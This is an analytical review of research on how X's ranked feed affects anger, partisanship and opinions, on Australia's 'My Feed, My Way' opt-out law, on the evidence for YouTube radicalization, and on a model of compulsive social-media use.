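Smitha Milli led the audit in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten in the ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets mixed in random order and said whether each was political, which way it leaned, what emotions it expressed and whether its author was hostile to the other side.

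Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets in either feed, so comparing the two feeds separates the effect of ranking from people's own choices.

The largest difference between the feeds was in anger. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and the gap was 0.75 among political tweets. Ranked tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the other side. After reading them, users felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. The researchers asked these questions immediately after each tweet, so the answers don't show whether the feelings lasted.

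Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared X's ranked and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023. They collected the first 100 posts that participants would see in each, about 268,000 posts per feed, and had a language model label them. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the ranked feed, and posts from news organizations were 58% less common. Conservative posts were about 20% more common there, and liberal posts about 3%.

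### Whether users wanted it

People might want to see angry posts, so Milli and colleagues asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Users rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feed with people's general values instead. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and the security of society, from a scheme that psychologists use across cultures. A language model labeled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers then worked out which values made a post more likely to reach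 the "For you" feed.

The study compared the order of each person's values with the order of the values the feed promoted, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 between people's values and the posts from accounts they followed, so people generally followed accounts that shared their values. It was −0.15 between people's values and what the ranking promoted. The ranking favored posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

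A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and people may welcome posts that don't express their highest values. Someone who cares most about kindness may still want to see a post about burglaries on their street, which a model might label as being about security. Milli's question about each tweet is a more direct measure, and the ranked feed scored slightly higher on it overall. But the correlation shows that the ranking moved the feed away from what people had chosen by following accounts.

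The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans.

To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. Democrats and Republicans both tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. But their replies showed almost no correlation with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to argue, and Twitter's published formula gives replies far more weight than likes. The researchers suggest that this creates a loop in which a Democrat replies angrily to a post, the model learns that such posts draw replies, and the feed shows that person more of them.

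The loop is plausible but untested, as the researchers acknowledge. The evidence about replies is also thin. The study had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies were 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies across both parties. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper and reports that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. But in the study, likes and reposts made up the great majority of engagement, and they went to posts that matched people's values.

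If engagement is a poor guide to what users want, a platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly 20 tweets that each user had rated. They scored a tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up a feed that was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

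But nearly all of that improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Compared with Twitter's feed, the new feed had about as many tweets attacking the other side and did not significantly change how readers felt about either party. People's stated preferences included hearing less from their political opponents. A feed that perfectly follows those preferences could therefore still leave the country just as hostile, because each user's hostility harms other people.

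The researchers also tried ranking the less hostile tweet higher when a user had rated two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. But the simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had included more.

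Research outside politics is more encouraging about stated preferences. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually want with ones based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But with those based on their ideal preferences, they felt that their time was better spent and that they were better off, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that chose recommendations by counting clicks would therefore miss these benefits, including customers' greater willingness to pay.

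Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested their value-based ranking in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people. Participants were able to use the controls to build feeds that reflected their values, and these feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. This shows that people can specify what they want from a ranker, but not that they would keep using such a feed for months.

### Switching the ranked feed on and off

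Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether the ranked feed changes people's opinions. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 finished the study. At the start, 76% were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them a small sum to stay on it.

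The study therefore contains two experiments. The first compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked feed with people who stayed on the chronological feed, among the roughly 1,200 who had been using it. The second compares people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological feed with people who stayed on the ranked feed, among the roughly 3,760 who had been using it.

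| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Up 0.14 standard deviations | Down 0.06, not significant |
| Giving priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | Up 4.7 points | Up 0.9, not significant |
| Calling the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | Up 5.5 points | Down 1.0, not significant |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | Up 7.4 points | Down 0.8, not significant |
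| Following a conservative account | Up 3.7 points | Up 0.2, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations to the right, and switching it off moved the index 0.017 in the same direction. The switch-off group was three times as large, so the experiment would very probably have detected a leftward move of 0.12 in that group.

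The researchers attribute this difference to people continuing to follow accounts that ranking introduced them to. For example, someone who uses the chronological feed might try "For you," see a post by a conservative activist and follow the account. The activist's posts would still appear after that person returned to "Following." When the researchers examined people's chronological feeds after the experiment, they found that those who had switched ranking on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had not. Switching ranking off had no such effect, because people kept following the same accounts.

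This is good evidence that ranking changes whom people follow. The evidence that following those accounts changed their opinions is more indirect. Only about 560 people in the switch-on comparison let the researchers see which accounts they followed, and the researchers did not separately randomize which accounts people followed.

A bigger problem is that the comparison between switching on and switching off involves two different kinds of people. X's default was the ranked feed, so everyone in the switch-on group had already opted out of it. They were older, better educated and more likely to be white, and they used X more for serious news. When the researchers reweighted the groups to match on these traits, the results held. But people who avoid ranked feeds might also differ in ways no survey recorded, such as how much they like to be in control, and that might change how they react to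 one. To rule this out, researchers would need to randomize the first feed new users see.

The results suggest that Republicans and independents moved to the right while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small for the researchers to test this reliably. They warn that the effects would probably be smaller for people who seldom use X.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's existing ranking, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking themselves in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, a revised version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025. Piccardi's team recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose "For you" feeds were at least 5% political and ran a ten-day experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each feed to a server, where a language model scored the political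 posts on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or distrust of the other side. A post that showed at least four kinds counted as hostile.

After three days with the usual feed, the extension began changing it. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of the treated group, which cut the number they saw by about 91%. In the other it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised the number they saw by about 23%. Each experiment had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. Afterwards, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

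Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change equals at least three years of the average trend in the United States, but the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the second is about as uncertain. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but these differences did not appear in the survey at the end.

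The experiment ran for a week and measured the effect the next day, so it can't show whether the warmth lasted. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a larger experiment, randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, each applied to Facebook, Reddit and X together for six months around the 2024 election. Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees.

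The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that two of the rankings, taken individually, made people less hostile by a statistically significant amount. One added news stories from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, matched to the user's interests. The other raised posts that software rated as likely to bring people together and lowered those it rated as insulting or outraged. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X. They also reported a somewhat worse experience, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the organizers guess that this is because news about the other side is "just kind of a downer."

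### Why Meta's experiments found so little

These results conflict with Meta's less than they seem to. Neither Gauthier and colleagues' experiment nor the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram detectably changed affective polarization. The opinions that changed on X were about current events, such as the investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine. People had probably thought less about these than about which party they disliked.

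Meta's chronological experiment also only switched ranking off. If the effect of ranking lasts because people keep following accounts it led them to, switching it off for three months would show little effect even if switching it on had once had a large one. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has run the switch-on experiment on Facebook.

Politics also takes up much more of the feed on X than on Facebook. About half of the posts in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, whether or not the feed was ranked, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. More generally, Allen and Tucker say that "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok" (quoted in Beckwith, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*).

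The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed still shows hostile posts from the accounts a person follows, and it removes the entertaining posts that ranking promotes along with the angry ones. Meta's like-minded experiment removed posts from one side, whether or not they were hostile. Piccardi and colleagues removed only hostile posts, and almost all of them. Unsurprisingly, this precise change produced a clearer effect than the broad ones.

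The effects are small. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect of 0.03, about the same as the 0.031 that Allcott and colleagues estimated for people who left Facebook for the last weeks of the 2020 campaign. Only one of the two results was statistically significant, which makes them sound more different than they are. The Challenge's organizers argue that a platform using their rankings would see larger effects, because it could also change feeds on phones and because journalists and politicians would adapt what they post. That is reasonable, but no experiment has tested it.

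Switching on X's ranked feed had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero on affective polarization, which is the hardest result to fit with the argument about engagement. Milli and colleagues found that X's ranking showed people more hostile tweets, and Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing more hostile posts made people colder toward the other party. Together, these findings imply that switching on the ranked feed should have increased polarization at least a little. Perhaps the ranked feed adds too few hostile posts to matter, or its extra entertainment offsets them.

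Whether X's ranking makes polarization worse therefore depends on the alternative. The experiments provide no evidence that it does so relative to a chronological feed, but it probably does relative to a ranked feed that pushes down hostile posts. X could build such a feed, since academics did so with a browser extension.

### Engagement or the owner's politics

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and endorsed Trump in July 2024. When X's feed moves users to the right, its ranking might therefore favor conservative posts because people engage with them or because Musk agrees with them. Facebook's feed didn't raise this question.

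Some of the evidence suggests that the feed's conservative tilt came from optimizing for engagement. The experiment took place about a year before Musk's endorsement, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found that the feed Twitter introduced in 2016, long before Musk owned the company, already favored right-wing content. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, says the change in opinions may be "a by-product of the attention economy." On this view, an engagement ranker promotes whatever political posts people respond to, and on X in 2023 those happened to be more conservative.

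What X promoted and demoted also fits this view. The ranked feed raised the share of posts from liberal activists by 3.1 percentage points and from conservative activists by 2.8. It cut posts from liberal news outlets by a little over half, and posts from conservative outlets by a similar proportion. Liberal outlets had supplied far more of the chronological feed, so these cuts removed more liberal posts. A good part of the rightward tilt could come from X showing fewer posts from news organizations in general.

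The feed's demotion of news posts has two possible explanations. The platform may want to keep people from leaving through the links that news posts often contain, or its owner may dislike the press.

The earlier *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found no general tilt to the right. For far-left participants, Twitter amplified tweets from far-left accounts they followed by about 22%. The effect shrank as the accounts' politics moved further from the participant's own. A ranker that predicts what each person will respond to would be expected to produce this pattern, but the audit had only 51 far-left participants and a wide margin of error.

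None of this rules out the possibility that X deliberately favors conservative posts. A better test would take liberal and conservative posts that the model expects to get equal engagement from the same user, and check whether X ranks them equally. If X ranked the conservative posts higher, something other than predicted engagement would be affecting the order. Outsiders can't easily run this test because they see the order of the posts but not the predictions behind it. X published an update to its ranking code in 2026, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of that code, describes a system that still scores posts on signals such as likes, replies, reposts and blocks. The published code is useful evidence, but it can't show whether X runs exactly that code or how X trained the model that makes the predictions.

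The party gap that Epstein and colleagues found in the fall of 2024, after the endorsement, doesn't settle the question either. The feed could fit Republicans' values better than Democrats' because Democrats argue in the replies, or because of a deliberate change. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) also reports that the exact reason is unclear.

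"Operator-aligned" means only that a system pursues the objective its operator chose, so whether the term fits X's feed depends on what X chose. If X chose engagement, the feed fits the argument that Edelman and colleagues make. It delivered engagement but also changed political opinions, which X may not have wanted. Any effect of that change on elections would then be an externality, which a different business model or a tax on the harm might reduce.

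If X chose to spread its owner's politics, its feed would serve its operator just as much as one optimized for engagement, but the cause would be the owner's willingness to give up revenue for influence, not a distorted market incentive. Charging users a subscription therefore wouldn't change the feed. Fixes that don't reduce engagement, like Facebook's decision to ignore the angry reaction, wouldn't appeal to such an owner either, because the political effect would be the purpose. The problem would be one person's control over what millions of people read, an old worry about newspaper owners.

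The evidence from 2023 favors engagement as the main explanation, though it can't rule out a mix of the two. Even so, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's alternative rankings increased time on X by about 0.32 minutes a day, which suggests that X could have shown people fewer hostile posts and gained some engagement. That looks more like the result of using a crude proxy than of trading users' welfare for profit. But the increase was small, and X may care about other measures the experiment didn't track, such as how often people come back after six months.

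### Australia's opt-out

Australia's Parliament voted a framework called "My Feed, My Way" into law on November 25, 2026, and the communications minister announced a 12-month transition, according to GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026). Users will be able to make a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow their default every time they sign in.

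Under the bill that the Australian government introduced in September, the ranked feed stays unless the user opts out, although some coverage described the change as a switch to chronological feeds by default. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026), for example, called it a plan to make algorithms opt-in. Platforms have to send new and existing users a notification offering a choice of default feed, according to *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (Associated Press, 2026). Platforms that break the rules face fines of up to A$109 million. Most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026).

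The experiments suggest that switching to the chronological feed will do little to change existing X users' politics, at least at first. They will keep the accounts that ranking led them to follow, and turning ranking off for seven weeks did not change opinions. They will see more news and fewer activists, and may use the app less. Hutchinson reports that Meta and other platforms say engagement always falls with a chronological feed, and on Facebook in 2020 time spent fell by about a fifth.

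The choice of feed could matter most for new users. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about how the effect persists, someone who picks the chronological feed on the first day will end up following different accounts from someone who starts with "For you." But a new user follows nobody, so the chronological feed starts out empty. Platforms will probably fill it by suggesting accounts, and those suggestions also come from recommender systems. An opt-out that covers the feed but not the suggestions would leave out the part of the system that Gauthier and colleagues' results point to.

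The case for opting people out by default is weaker than most experts seem to think. In 2020, Facebook's chronological feed showed people fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources, although Meta's emergency measures exaggerated the difference in sources. Twitter's users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall and disliked it only for politics. A rule that lets each person choose fits this evidence better than a single default for everyone, provided people do choose. Only 24% of the active users in Gauthier and colleagues' sample had left X's default, and a notification may not raise that share much if people dismiss it as they dismiss cookie requests.

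The changes that did reduce hostility in experiments kept ranking but altered what it rewarded. A government could require such changes instead of a chronological feed, but it would then be deciding which political posts count as hostile, and it might abuse that power. An inspector can check whether a feed is chronological without reading the posts.

The law will also change feeds across a whole country, which the experiments on individuals could not do. If enough Australians opt out, newspapers and politicians there may start to write differently, and researchers could compare them with their counterparts in New Zealand or Canada. The comparison will be rough, because people will choose their feeds instead of being assigned them at random. Researchers will need to start collecting posts before the transition ends to make the comparison possible.

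## YouTube and the radicalization claim

The experiments on X found small shifts in opinion over a few weeks, but critics accuse YouTube of a much larger effect. They say the company built its recommender to raise watch time, the minutes people spend viewing, and that the software therefore leads ordinary viewers step by step to extreme videos. In a 2018 New York Times column, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, videos of Hillary Clinton led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She concluded that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century."

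Many writers now treat the radicalization claim as settled. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on the ethics of recommenders, reports it as a research finding. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which describes a lecture for students, says such algorithms "have been shown" to draw people into far-right extremism. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites Tufekci's column for what YouTube showed people who watched Trump or Bernie Sanders. Many papers cite that column, but it reports one person's observations.

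### From clicks to watch time to surveys

In 2012, YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in ranking videos, starting with suggested videos in March and extending the change to search results in October. It described the early results as "less clicking, more watching." In a post explaining the change, YouTube said people watched over 4 billion hours a month on the site, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, so it had a lot of growing to do. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports the company's figure that watch time then grew by 50% a year.

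Watch time doesn't show whether someone valued a video or merely kept watching it. YouTube says it later added likes, dislikes, surveys and a measure of "time well spent."

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules. Kelleher (2019), in *Up Next*, noted that BuzzFeed had published a feature the day before on how autoplay led viewers toward such videos. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that views of this content from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States by June. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported that more than 30 changes had cut by 70% the time Americans spent watching borderline content recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

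These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how much people kept watching through subscriptions, searches and links. But they are some of the best evidence that the old recommender mattered. If changing the ranking removed most of the viewing that came through recommendations, the ranking had been causing much of it. Like Facebook when it weakened the reshare term for political and health posts, YouTube made a change that could hardly reduce its main metric. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On 'Borderline' Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%* gives the company's estimate that borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of American watch time.

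### Following the commenters

Outsiders usually can't see what people watch on YouTube, so Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues looked at who comments. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), they collected 72 million comments from 349 channels. They sorted the channels into mainstream media, the "Intellectual Dark Web" (academics and podcast hosts who discuss taboo subjects), the "Alt-lite" (right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but often flirt with their ideas) and the openly extreme "Alt-right."

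Of the people the researchers could trace who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos in 2017, about 12% commented on an Alt-right video by the following year, compared with about 5% of those who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of the people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder channels.

The comments show that people moved toward the Alt-right, but not why. The study started with people who had never commented on an Alt-right video, so it could only find movement in that direction. Alt-right channels had published only about a fifth of their videos before 2016, so a viewer in 2013 had much less of their material to comment on.

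Horta Ribeiro and colleagues separately tested the recommender by simulating a viewer who clicked on suggestions at random. When this viewer started from an Alt-lite channel and followed recommended channels for five steps, it came across an Alt-right channel about one time in 25. When it followed recommended videos instead, the chance was about one in 2,000. They collected the suggestions between May and July 2019, after YouTube had started its changes, and without logging in, so the suggestions weren't tailored to anyone. They warned against bold conclusions about the algorithm, but others often left out that warning when citing the study.

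### What people watched

Browsing records are better evidence than comments because they include people who watch without commenting. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30% as a small audience watched more, while the number of people who mainly watched these channels declined slightly after a peak in late 2016.

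Far-right videos were no more common later in a sitting or in longer sittings, though they should have been if the recommender was leading people toward them. In sittings of at least 20 videos, they were slightly more common near the beginning.

The researchers also checked which page each person had visited just before a far-right video. It was another YouTube video 36% of the time, the YouTube homepage 8% of the time and an outside website 41% of the time. Since YouTube also chooses what appears on the homepage, its recommender could account for up to about 44% of these views, or somewhat more if people had videos playing in background tabs. But viewers of mainstream left-leaning videos came from another video 40% of the time, so recommendations were not an unusually important route to the far right. Facebook's figure for extremist group joins had no such comparison.

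Movement between audiences didn't fit the claim well either. In an average month, about 2% of people who mainly watched "anti-woke" channels, a category close to the Intellectual Dark Web, switched to mainly watching far-right ones. About 6% of the far-right audience went the other way.

These records show what people chose but not what YouTube offered them. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, filled that gap. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension save the recommendations beside each video they opened. The researchers used experts' lists to label channels "alternative" (Joe Rogan's is the most prominent) or "extremist" (such as that of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader). They then defined a rabbit hole by adding one condition at a time:

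| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants met all the conditions and ended up at an extremist channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views of these channels, and the equivalent figure for alternative channels was 93%. Participants who had expressed more hostility toward women in a 2018 survey also watched far more of this material in 2020.

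The table treats a recommendation as harmless if the viewer already subscribed to a channel of that type. But the viewer may have first found that channel through a recommendation, as participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study found accounts on X. If so, some of what looks like demand in 2020 would be the result of recommendations from 2016. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues raise a similar possibility, and note that the old recommender may also have shaped the attitudes they measured in 2018. They call their count a lower bound. YouTube has over 250 million American users, so 1% would be about 2.5 million people.

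### Bots that copy real viewers

Researchers can also program bots to watch YouTube and record its suggestions. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) argues that bots without a viewing history understate the problem, because real users train the recommender by watching. In the later *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon and colleagues therefore gave their bots political viewing histories before recording suggestions. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant of the suggestions went from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing bots and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing bots as the bots followed them. YouTube suggested plenty of videos that matched these bots' politics, but the videos hardly became more extreme.

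A bot like this still can't show what a person would have watched anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this by having bots copy real people. They took 125 viewing histories from a desktop panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always watched the top suggestion in the sidebar, one a random sidebar suggestion and one a random homepage suggestion.

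The bots that followed YouTube's suggestions ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that watched what the person watched. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material in the viewing history. Other things equal, 20 more far-right videos among the first 60 widened the gap for the bot that took the top suggestion by about 0.06, or three-quarters of a standard deviation of the partisanship scores. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate person's videos. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

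This is the strongest evidence against the claim for the period since 2019, but it doesn't entirely separate the software's influence from the viewer's. The researchers treated people's viewing histories as their preferences, but YouTube's suggestions had helped shape those histories. Suppose the sidebar offers 18 ordinary videos and two extreme ones, and a viewer always clicks on an extreme one. A bot that clicks at random ends up watching mostly ordinary videos, while the viewer ends up watching extreme ones, and the method attributes the difference to the viewer. The viewer did choose those videos, but the method doesn't show what they would have found on a site that never offered them.

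### Slanting the recommendations on purpose

The claim also depends on the videos changing people's minds. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a site they built to look like YouTube. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next, up to five videos in all. Some got four suggestions split evenly between the two sides, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't.

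The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had almost no detectable effect on their opinions, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. An experiment on the same topic with a different sample found neither effect. In the fourth experiment, the researchers simulated a rabbit hole by assigning some people a fixed series of increasingly extreme videos, while others got a series that stayed equally extreme throughout. The escalation made no detectable difference.

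Slanted suggestions did not always increase watch time either. They reduced it by 4.9 minutes among moderates who started with a conservative video on guns, a large loss when the average session lasted 23 minutes. In another experiment, they increased it by 7.3 minutes among moderates who started with a liberal video on the minimum wage. If a system predicts what each person will keep watching, maximizing watch time is no general reason to recommend extreme videos to people who will stop watching.

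The sessions were short, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not test white nationalism or vaccines, the subjects that worry people most.

### The people who did become more extreme

Few studies have followed people whose views became more extreme. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how willing they were to support groups that break the law or use violence for their side. The researchers compared the YouTube histories of 52 people whose answers had become much more extreme with those of 286 whose answers had changed little.

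The 52 people watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language about grievances. But their exposure to anger fell by about 30% over the year, while it rose by 11% in the other group. This is the opposite of what steady radicalization would look like. The channels they favored were mostly news channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC, and used about 40% more angry language than channels they did not favor. When these people watched more anger, the channels tended to produce more of it a few days later, and the reverse also held. That resembles the supply effect on Facebook, but viewers and channels were also reacting to the same news, such as the invasion of Ukraine. The study also did not record what YouTube recommended.

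### What the studies leave out

Several independent findings point toward viewer demand as the explanation. Heavy viewers of far-right videos also visited far-right websites, often arrived through outside links, subscribed to the channels and held resentful views before researchers began tracking them. All of this could have happened without a recommender, and a feed limited to subscriptions would still have shown them most of what they watched.

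The evidence is weakest for the years when critics accused YouTube of radicalizing viewers. Only the 2020 browsing study observed many people's viewing before YouTube's 2019 changes, and it did not record their recommendations. Its session data make it unlikely that viewers commonly moved to extreme videos within one evening, but it could have missed a slower shift over two years through occasional suggested videos and new subscriptions. Nobody outside the company can rerun the 2017 recommender to check.

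Averages can also hide harm to a few viewers. The bot study had only 17 histories in its most far-right group, and the 2026 survey included 52 people who became more extreme. If recommendations had helped radicalize one viewer in 10,000, none of these studies could have reliably detected it, though on YouTube that would be a great many people. This possibility keeps the question open but isn't evidence that the harm happened.

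YouTube is a good example of a system that did what its operator chose, since the company wanted watch time and got it, but a poor example of optimization radicalizing the public. Its recommender probably did spread more borderline material before 2019, going by the company's own figures. But the evidence that it turned large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists is weak, and for the period since 2019, the best comparison suggests that people choose more partisan videos than the software does.

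Edelman and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on radicalization, which isn't among the harms they list. But people who do cite it weaken the general argument, because anyone who looks up the studies will find that the most famous harm is the least supported, and may reasonably wonder about the rest. The claim's popularity also shows how easily people accept a plausible mechanism in place of a measurement, and they could do the same with predictions about other AI systems that serve their operators. For a company that set out to raise watch time, a more direct question is whether people wanted to spend those hours watching, which none of these studies measured.

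## Compulsive use measured by experiment

Someone who watches YouTube for three hours may be glad of all three, or may have meant to stop after one. Economists usually assume that people's choices show what they want, an assumption called revealed preference, but the viewing record alone doesn't show how much of that time people regret. Economists can ask people how much they want to use an app next week, before any temptation arises, and compare the answers with what happens. They can also offer a tool that locks the app after a set time, which people have no reason to want if they expect to use the app exactly as much as they wish.

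### Longer sessions, worse results

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl without thinking. The host, who wants everyone to be happy, concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. The user looks at posts one after another, and the impulsive self reacts to each post first. With probability p, the post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next post without deciding anything. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each post while its interest lasts, and its interest continues after each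 post with probability q. Each post also takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Once the reflective self loses interest, further posts give it no value but still take up that time.

Two formulas follow:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In the first formula, 1/(1 − q) is the average number of posts the reflective self wanted, and p/(1 − p) is the average number viewed afterwards because the impulsive self kept going. The second formula is the gain from the wanted posts minus the loss from the extra ones. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects a net benefit.

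Suppose a post is worth 1.5 while interest lasts, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1. A company tries one change to its feed that makes posts more tempting and another that makes them interesting for longer.

| Feed | p | q | Posts viewed | Unwanted posts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 9/10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| More tempting | 8/10 | 9/10 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| More interesting | 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 0 | 7 |

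Both changes lengthen the average session from 10 posts to 14, so a company that measures session length can't tell them apart. The user loses four-fifths of the original benefit with the tempting feed, while the interesting one adds to it.

If the company keeps making posts more tempting, sessions reach 15 posts when p is 5/6, and the user's net benefit is exactly zero. Beyond that point the user stops opening the app, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation changes, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user no better off than staying away. If more tempting posts are also better posts, a little more temptation can help the user at first, but the longest sessions still bring no net benefit.

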